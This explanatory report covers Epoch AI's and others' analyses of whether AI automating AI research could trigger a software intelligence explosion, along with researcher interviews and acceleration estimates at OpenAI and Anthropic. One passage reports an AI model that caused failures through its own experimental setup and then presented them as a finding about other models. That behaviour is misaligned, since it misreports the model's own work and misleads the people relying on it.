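# Epoch AI's analyses of automated AI research and the limits of adding AI researchers

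## Epoch AI's question and the model of research behind it

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that studies trends in artificial intelligence, including how much computing power developers use, how capable their systems are, and how those systems may affect the economy. Since 2024 its staff have also studied whether AI progress would speed up, and keep speeding up, if AI systems took over the work that AI companies now employ people to do in finding better ways to build AI.

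If a developer with a thousand human researchers gained a million AI researchers, each as good as its best people, but no new chips, how much faster would its AI improve? Ho and Whitfill (2025) open *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* with much the same case and note that experts disagree wildly about the answer. Some expect the AI researchers to find algorithms that make smarter AI, which then finds even better algorithms, until several years of progress fit into one. This is usually called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research makes software progress accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Others agree that progress would speed up but expect this loop to break, because new algorithms may get harder to find or because research may depend on computing power ("compute"), which a company cannot copy the way it copies a program.

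### The institute and its authors

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the institute began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine-learning models. They founded the institute after their 2022 paper on trends in training compute did well. It relies on donations and aims to supply evidence without serving any particular agenda.

The current and former Epoch AI researchers most relevant here are David Owen, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu, Anson Ho and Matthew Barnett. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen asked researchers which parts of their work AI could take over, and when. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho worked on the economics. Their survey, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), covers ways to measure how well research effort turns into results. *Announcing Epoch* lists Besiroglu as one of Epoch AI's seven founding members.

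Three of the five have since left. In *Announcing Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) launched a company that builds simulated workplaces and tests for training AI, with the aim of "the full automation of the economy". Barnett had already left Epoch by then, and the other two planned to stay for about another month, according to Dyos (2025) in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. The founders are betting that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary jobs, and much less from "geniuses in a data center". Erdil and Besiroglu hold similar views as forecasters. According to the description of their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they doubt that an intelligence explosion is plausible but expect explosive economic growth. Their research views therefore align with their commercial interest, though this doesn't settle whether the views are right.

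Epoch publishes formal reports and papers, as well as a weekly newsletter of shorter, more opinionated pieces. According to the newsletter's page, Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates*, posts reflect their authors' views and the institute does not necessarily endorse them. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) lists a total of 37 such posts for that year. Much of the debate over automated research, including Ho and Whitfill's essay, has appeared in the newsletter, so it is often wrong to attribute a claim by Erdil or Ho to Epoch as a whole.

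### Software progress and effective compute

Developers can make a more capable model by using more compute to train it, or by using the same compute better. The second way is software progress, which includes new model designs, new training methods and better training data. In a 2026 newsletter post for Epoch AI, Ho defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability.

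Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software. If a model took 10^25 arithmetic operations to train last year, and this year's methods reach the same level with a fifth as many, efficiency has risen fivefold. A developer who again uses 10^25 operations gets a model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 with the old methods, so its effective compute is 5 × 10^25. Ho's best guess is that efficiency has been rising about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. A software intelligence explosion would be a runaway rise in efficiency while physical compute stayed constant.

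Forethought, another research organisation, names two inputs to software progress in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. One is cognitive labour, the thinking that goes into designing better algorithms. The other is experiment compute, the part of a developer's computing power used to test research ideas.

The second input matters because even a clever researcher can't always work out which ideas are good without it. AI researchers often find that a method's value at small scale is a poor guide to its value at large scale. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The reverse happens too. Training a model to reason at length before it answers would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2 (2019), yet it became very important with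 models the size of GPT-4 (2023). Someone could have had the idea earlier, but they would have needed the bigger model to find out that it worked.

In the million-researcher scenario, labour grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same. Those chips now have to run both the AI researchers and their experiments.

### The Jones equation

To turn the picture into a prediction, Epoch borrows an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 to describe productivity growth in a whole economy. Economists have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion to the 2024 survey, writes it like this:

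$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of A, the efficiency of the software. If A rises by 50 percent in a year, the left side is roughly 0.4, because the equation uses a continuous growth rate. E is research effort, such as the number of researchers. θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. When β is above zero, every improvement already made slows the next one down. With β = 1, a doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given team can achieve. A fixed team then adds the same absolute amount each year, so that efficiency goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, and growth falls from 100 percent to 50 to 33. To keep A growing at a steady percentage, the developer has to keep enlarging the team.

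λ (lambda) captures what happens when many people work at once. At λ = 1, twice the researchers means twice the speed. Below 1 there is a loss, which economists call "stepping on toes": people duplicate each other's work, or wait for results that they need before they can go on. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times the researchers to double the speed, and a thousandfold increase speeds things up only about 32 times.

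Neither exponent decides the long-run outcome by itself. Their ratio does, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Suppose effort and efficiency are both growing at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side has to be constant too, and this is possible only if the push from growing effort exactly cancels the drag from harder ideas:

$$\lambda \times (\text{growth rate of } E) = \beta \times (\text{growth rate of } A)$$

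Solving for r gives the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. In steady growth, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. For example, r is 1 if doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

### Why the threshold is 1

As long as humans do the research, E depends on hiring. Under full automation it depends on A. Let A stand for the hours of research, in human terms, that a unit of compute yields when it runs AI researchers, and let c be the fixed stock of compute that runs them. Total research effort is then

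$$E = cA$$

Better software now means more research effort, because the same chips run more researchers. Put cA in place of E in the Jones equation and collect the powers of A:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Everything on the right is constant except A raised to the power λ − β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises. The dividing line is λ = β, or r = 1. Epoch AI calls the case above this line "foom" and the case below it "fizzle", terms it borrows from the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

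By the same equation, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, or equivalently 2^(β(1 − r)). With β = 1, this factor is 2^(−0.4), about 0.76, at r = 1.4, and 2^(0.17), about 1.12, at r = 0.83. These values of r are close to Epoch's 2024 estimates for computer vision and for a chess program. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take the following times.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months it takes at r = 1.4 | Months it takes at r = 0.83 |
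|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| 3rd | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| 5th | 4.0 | 19.2 |
| 10th | 1.0 | 34.7 |

Ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold, take just under four years in the first case and eighteen in the second. In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even an infinite number of doublings would take only about fifty months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. No real system reaches infinity, so the equation must stop holding at some point, but it can't be used to predict where.

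The choice of β = 1 affects how quickly growth accelerates, but not whether it does. In the first case it requires λ = 1.4, which would mean that researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill regard values of λ above 1 as unrealistic. But λ = 0.7 with β = 0.5 also gives r = 1.4, and growth then accelerates more gently, with each doubling taking 0.87 times as long as the last.

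### What the threshold leaves open

Progress can speed up sharply for a while even when r is below 1. In the earlier example, a developer's research force jumps from a thousand to a million. If β = 1 and λ = 0.5, then r is 0.5, well within the range where growth fades instead of feeding on itself. Progress still speeds up about 32 times on the day of the jump. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 1.4 times as long as the last, and the pace returns to its old level only after ten doublings, when the software is already a thousand times as efficient. Because r is a poor guide to the size of the first burst, Ho and Whitfill caution that it governs mainly the long run.

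The equation's prediction for the size of that burst is also its least believable. The equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so under it, enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any length of time. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't deliver infinite progress in five minutes, since experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. Jones wrote the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and economists haven't fitted it to anything close to a thousandfold jump.

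One weakness of the step E = cA is that it treats progress as more researchers, whereas most people who talk about an intelligence explosion have smarter ones in mind. The step holds exactly for software that makes AI cheaper to run, since halving the cost of a researcher doubles the number of researchers. When software makes AI cheaper to train, the gain is a more capable model, and the step holds only if research ability rises in proportion to effective training compute. There is little data on whether it does. Ho and Whitfill point out that endless copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little, and correcting for intelligence could raise or lower r.

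Holding the chips fixed, on the other hand, makes the test strict. In practice developers keep buying hardware, so c would grow and E would rise faster than A. Erdil and colleagues model an economy that reinvests part of its output in capital, which feeds research. Growth in that economy becomes explosive once r + α exceeds 1, where α is the exponent on capital in the production function. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion on fixed chips but may still allow one in which software and hardware grow together.

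The most serious omission has the opposite effect. The model treats research labour as the only input to software progress and leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so the million new researchers never have to share the chips that the original thousand were using. Epoch AI calls this a critical assumption and grants that experiments probably play a big role, and that better software may do little to reduce the compute they need. If so, the model overstates the case for an explosion. Epoch also notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers try more complex ideas. The omission also affects the measurement of r, because anyone who counts only researchers will credit them with progress that growing experiment compute helped to produce.

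## What AI researchers say can be automated, and what has been automated

The equation for full automation, E = cA, holds only once AI does all of the research. How far away that is depends on how AI researchers spend their time and which of their tasks AI can take over.

### What researchers expected

In 2024, Owen interviewed eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities, all of whom had published at leading conferences or had similar experience. The UK government's AI Safety Institute funded the work. Owen asked open-ended questions and looked for recurring themes, so the study provides more detail about the researchers' reasons than numerical data.

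The participants described research as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, building an experiment, running it and interpreting the result. Forming hypotheses is vital but seems to take little time. Writing code and finding bugs take far longer, even for senior people who also plan and manage.

All eight participants expected engineering to drive the automation of their work over the next five years, but they disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to write code and run experiments from a plain-language description. Four expected helpful assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The other two expected little effect on research. One participant called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper bound.

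The researchers named five obstacles to automation. The first was reliability. If an agent reported that a new model design had failed, a researcher couldn't tell whether the design was bad or the agent had made a mistake. AI was also poor at open-ended planning, such as finding a way to raise a score from 75 to 80 percent. Its long-context reasoning was weak, so it could take in a whole code repository but not use it well. Its reasoning was too shallow for hard design problems, such as writing code that suits both the model and the chip. It also lacked novelty, which matters because frontier work includes training methods that nobody has got to work on small models.

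Owen also showed participants sample tasks from tests of AI research ability that were still in development. One was to replace an existing model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to the others, with "sparse attention", which reduces computation by skipping most of the comparisons. The AI then had to retrain the model briefly and measure the result. Another was to fix a bug in code that runs several streams of work at once using CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its chips.

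One participant had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention and estimated that a model able to do this would automate "60% of my time". Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months, and said the most useful help would be with bugs that produce wrong results without raising an error.

Six of the eight researchers interviewed said that AI able to solve such tasks would automate a substantial share of their working hours. Six of the eight also doubted that AI would be able to solve them in the near future. Eight interviews are too few to establish how common these views were, but they provide specific predictions to check.

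In August and September 2025, another team interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The researchers largely agreed that agents would grow from assistants into autonomous AI developers, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Owen's participants had disagreed mainly about when AI would automate engineering, but they were asked different questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. In the later interviews, university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies, who see more of the newest systems but also have a stake in the answer. Twenty of the 25 counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep the strongest coding and research systems increasingly for internal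 use.

### Why hours saved are not speed gained

Automating "60% of my time" would speed up research less than the percentage may suggest. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 24 of them on tasks that AI can do and 16 on everything else. If AI does its part instantly and nobody has to check it, the same work takes 16 hours, so output rises 40/16 = 2.5 times. A faster AI can't raise it further while the other tasks still take 16 hours.

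More generally, if AI takes over a share f of the hours and does that part s times as fast, output rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With f = 0.6, AI that works ten times as fast multiplies output by 2.2, and AI that works a thousand times as fast multiplies it by 2.5. If the researcher spends six hours of a 40-hour week reviewing the AI's work, even instant AI multiplies output by only 40/22, or about 1.8.

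*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, to AI progress as a whole. It argues that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup in the parts that suit AI brings only a small speedup overall.

The formula also helps compare forecasts. The 50 percent productivity gain that one of Owen's participants thought extremely optimistic would require AI to eliminate a third of working hours. Another participant estimated that debugging takes up about 70 percent of coding time. If coding fills half of that person's week, automating all debugging would save 35 percent of their hours and raise output to at most about 1.5 times its current level.

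The limit rises steeply near the end, from 10 times at 90 percent automation to 20 times at 95, so automating the last few tasks matters more than automating the first few. The formula could be too pessimistic because it assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When coding takes little effort, they can try ideas they would otherwise have skipped, at least until they run out of experiment compute.

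### Epoch's list of research tasks

Finding which of an AI researcher's tasks resist automation requires a list of those tasks. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed one in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). O\*NET is a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, and economists often use it to study automation. Its closest match to an AI researcher is a broad entry for computer scientists, in which the first task, analysing problems and developing solutions "involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything an AI researcher does.

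Denain and colleagues list over sixty narrower tasks and rate each by how much current AI automates it. The tasks fall into six categories: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, consists of monitoring runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. Monitoring runs means watching training and evaluation in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and getting the run back on course.

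| Rating | What AI contributes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional help with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text |
| 2 | Real speedups on parts of the task, while a human drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Large chunks of the work, under close human direction |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a human supervises and approves |
| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement |

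The authors made the list because they distrust the usual ways of forecasting automation, which extend a trend in something easy to measure. Some forecasters extrapolate effective compute, but then have to guess how much of it would match the best human researchers. Others use the "time horizon" developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

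Denain and colleagues object that the tasks behind the time horizon leave out much of what makes research hard. Fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model is very different from coordinating five projects across a million lines of code with no clear test of success. A task list would at least let forecasters see which parts of the job a better benchmark score covers.

The ratings are the authors' judgements, which they call quite subjective, and an average rating wouldn't translate into a speedup. Some tasks take far more time than others, and by Amdahl's law a single slow task stuck at 2 could matter more than several quick ones that reach 5. It is also unclear which tasks AI would have to take over to start an intelligence explosion. AIs doing research may not need to write summary memos for each other, for instance, and may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

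### What agents do at OpenAI

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into the categories from Epoch's list. In January, most of that output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, output had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the total.

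This fits the 2024 prediction that engineering would be automated first, but less closely than it seems, because OpenAI measured how much text agents produced. Owen's participants had said that planning is vital but takes little time, so it would probably be a small share of the text even if AI did all of it.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by task. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Both kinds of task count as engineering, so the broad category that all eight participants used in 2024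 was too coarse to predict this difference.

Even so, the optimists of 2024 have been the most accurate so far. They were forecasting five years ahead, and after only two, OpenAI's researchers routinely have agents write code and monitor runs. In September OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two participants who expected little effect on research were wrong, and the six who doubted that AI would soon manage tasks like the two samples look too cautious. However, the optimists predicted agents that would work on their own, and many of OpenAI's still need help. From January to July, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks required at least one human intervention.

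Company records like these cover more real work than any interview study could, but only the work that researchers choose to delegate. If researchers delegate only tasks they expect to succeed, the success rate makes the whole job look more automated than it is. The rate can also understate how much agents have improved, if researchers respond to better agents by delegating harder tasks. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge success and excluded cases with uncertain outcomes.

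Usage figures are an even less direct measure of the pace of research. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but its compute had grown a lot over the same period. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because its researchers will spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

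### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Asking employees how much faster they work is a poor way to estimate overall progress. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about an Anthropic productivity survey, including exactly what was asked and how long people spent answering.

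METR later tried to measure progress more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

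The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

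METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. That is more than the 50 percent gain in personal productivity that one of Owen's participants treated as an upper bound, although the two figures measure different things. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

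Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz grants that, with public models alone, someone could argue that there was one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate.

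Anthropic had been more cautious in public, describing the speedup from AI in an August report as significant but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private, unredacted version gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

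### Where agents still fail

Results look much weaker when AI has to produce finished work to a professional standard. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected any of this work or sent it back for revision if a human colleague had handed it in. Hong (2026) tested newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and again none met the employee standard.

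One failure in October closely resembles the reliability problem from 2024. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own setup had caused them.

However, Epoch's test is biased towards showing failure. Its staff removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that AI does well, only those it fails will remain. Much of Epoch's work also differs from research at a company that trains models.

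Agents have done no better in other tests of original research. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two agents each tackled the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had web access and computing credits but couldn't see what the human authors had found. Those authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. R&D World reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections, with complaints about weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on a rival attempt at their own question. But Owen (2026) also answers "No" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval.

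All of this is consistent with METR's estimate. If researchers can hand half of their work to agents and spend little time checking it, their output can nearly double even if no agent can finish a research project alone.

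## Economic arguments that compute and time limit extra researchers

Even if AI overcomes the remaining obstacles and a developer can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow, those researchers will still need chips and time to test their ideas. Most of the economic case against a software intelligence explosion is based on this constraint.

### Erdil and Barnett's argument

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research needs both thought and experimental data, and that neither easily replaces the other. AI researchers could speed up software progress until they ran short of compute for experiments. The developer would then need more chips, and AI could greatly help produce them only if it was already in use throughout the chip supply chain, and probably in much of the wider economy. Erdil and Barnett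 conclude that a software intelligence explosion is unlikely by default.

They point out that experiment compute and software efficiency in AI have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, and that no other kind of software they looked at has grown as fast in either. In April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, appearing with Erdil on the Dwarkesh Podcast, added that traditional software has improved by about 30 percent a year, roughly in step with hardware. He said AI software did the same until the deep learning era, when both sped up. He also noted that new methods tend to come from labs with many chips, and that several of the most important ones, including the transformer design behind today's language models, make better use of compute.

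Patel doubted that the link was causal, since OpenAI had at first overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that when research needs two inputs, either can be the bottleneck, so a badly run company can waste its chips and lose. His reply explains the counterexample without showing that the link is causal. Investors' money paid for chips and researchers at the same time, so the two trends might have matched even if experiments mattered little.

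Erdil and Barnett's second piece of evidence is that software libraries, coding tools and laboratory equipment have already automated much research without any explosion. This evidence is weaker than it looks because both sides would have predicted the same result. By Amdahl's law, partial automation should have only a modest effect whether or not compute is a bottleneck. Erdil and Barnett also called the benefits marginal, which is harder to maintain after METR estimated in October 2026 that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast, mostly because of AI.

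The compute argument supports a wider claim that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work. This claim is based on US spending on labour in general, which is about 20 times its spending on research labour. Erdil and Barnett add that an AI able to do a researcher's whole job could do most other jobs too. One reply is that spending figures understate the value of research, since much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it.

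### The ceiling in the CES formula

Their third piece of evidence is from US manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett say that a value this low in AI research would end an explosion before software became ten times as efficient. They know of no good estimate for AI research itself.

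To see what 0.7 would mean, economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula, which assumes that one input is equally easy to swap for the other whatever the mix. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all measured so that today's level is 1. α is the weight on compute. ρ (rho) determines the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity of about 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.4.

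When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With ρ at −0.4, ten times the labour reduces this term to 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, while the compute term stays at 1 because compute is fixed at 1. With equal weights, the bracket is the average of the two terms, 0.7, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives a pace of 2.4. With unlimited labour, the bracket falls to 0.5 and the pace reaches its ceiling of 5.7.

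At ρ = 0 the elasticity is 1 and the formula turns into a simpler one, called Cobb-Douglas:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

This has no ceiling, though extra labour still brings diminishing returns. The table shows the pace of progress with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Research labour | Pace at ρ = −0.4 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
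| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

If ρ is below zero, an explosion on fixed chips cannot last, however high the returns to research effort (r). In the Cobb-Douglas case (ρ = 0) it can last, but with equal weights on compute and labour, r has to be above 2 instead of 1, because doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour.

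A limit on the pace of progress doesn't by itself limit total progress, and Davidson couldn't tell how Erdil and Barnett had arrived at "less than an order of magnitude". Their figure could follow if ideas get harder to find. With β = 1 in the Jones equation, progress slows to today's pace once software is 5.7 times as efficient, even with unlimited researchers. With β = 0.5, this happens at 32 times. The claim therefore depends on β as well as on the elasticity.

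### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks ρ in AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He has been told that economists' estimates for other fields run from −1.2 to −0.15, but he considers them a poor guide. Those estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Estimates that cover longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms find methods that suit whichever input has become plentiful. AI researchers that think quickly might find such methods in days or weeks.

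These points make the manufacturing figure less informative, but they don't all favour an explosion. If the formula fails far outside the range where economists have tested it, the true ceiling could be lower or higher. Factories also adapt partly by buying different machines, which a developer with a fixed stock of chips can't do.

Davidson also replies that the estimates describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. More capable researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small runs. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The researchers' median guess was that progress would be six times as fast. That alone would exceed the 5.7 ceiling, though none of the eight has seen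 such a company.

The history of AI also fits the formula poorly. In the 2025 podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the guests say that the compute used for the largest models has grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The number of researchers has grown far less. With ρ = −0.4, if labour and compute were in balance in 2012, labour should now be so scarce that extra chips are nearly worthless. If they are in balance today, extra researchers should have been nearly worthless in 2012. The industry has kept paying for both, which fits neither case.

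A sceptic can defend the formula by arguing that the scarce input is large experiments, close in size to the biggest training runs, rather than compute as such. The sceptic can also then answer another of Davidson's points, that better software lets a developer run more experiments on the same chips, because the experiments that matter grow as models grow. Davidson responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the number of large experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet software progress hasn't slowed. But the number of researchers rose over those years, which may have made up for the fall in large experiments, and the leading companies may have run as many of them as ever.

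Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu about a different survey by Kokotajlo. AI researchers who imagined having a thirtieth of their compute expected to make about a third of their usual progress. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the CES formula predicts about a ninth. To match the survey at the same ρ, the weight on compute has to fall from 0.5 to about 0.19, which raises the ceiling from 5.7 to about 60. The low ceiling therefore depends heavily on a weight that Davidson assumed. Erdil objected that a researcher who loses compute still learns from others who have kept theirs, and that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has a thirtieth of its compute. These objections are a good reason to think the survey understates how much compute matters, but they don't support any particular ceiling.

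Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines it as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. If efficiency now triples every year, a 100,000-fold rise means ten and a half years of progress in one year, well above the 5.7 ceiling. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, it means five years of progress, which even the low ceiling would allow if ideas didn't get harder to find.

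### More copies or faster thinking

Elasticity limits a large research force, and researchers also get in each other's way. With λ = 0.7 in the Jones equation, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research output by 2^0.7, or about 1.6. Epoch AI has used λ = 0.4, a value loosely based on data from the chess program Stockfish, which lowers the multiplier to about 1.3.

Doubling the speed at which each AI thinks avoids this loss, because the same number of researchers get twice as much thinking done. But it doesn't make training runs finish sooner. Suppose a project takes ten days, five of thinking and coding and five of waiting for results. At double speed it takes seven and a half days, so output rises 1.33 times. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double output. On these assumptions, doubling the speed beats doubling the copies at λ = 0.7 only if waiting takes up less than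 about 23 percent of the project.

Fast researchers can partly get around this limit by working on something else during a run or by choosing shorter experiments. They can also spread a run over more chips, but that leaves fewer chips for other experiments.

Extra copies also have to wait for training runs, but the Jones equation sets no limit on parallel research. In the appendix to their essay, Ho and Whitfill describe a fix proposed by the economist Phil Trammell, in which progress depends on a CES combination of research input and current software quality, with ρ below zero. A developer's existing software would then limit how much its researchers could achieve at any one time, however many it added. Unlike the compute ceiling, this limit rises as the software improves, and buying chips does not raise it directly. Ho and Whitfill think the change solves the problem but makes the model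 harder to estimate.

### GATE

Erdil also started the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, Epoch AI's largest attempt to model AI and the economy together. *GATE* (2025) describes a loop from investment to compute, then to automation, then to output, and back to investment.

An imaginary planner, who wants people to consume as much as possible over time, decides how much of the world's output to invest in AI. The money buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software. Expanding the stock of chips faster costs disproportionately more. Chips and software together determine effective compute, which the planner divides between training AI and running it.

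Training with more effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The default assumption is that AI can do all of them when training uses about 3 × 10^36 operations, compared with 5 × 10^25 for the largest training run at the start of 2025. The first figure is very uncertain, and Epoch AI considers values from 10^33 to 10^41.

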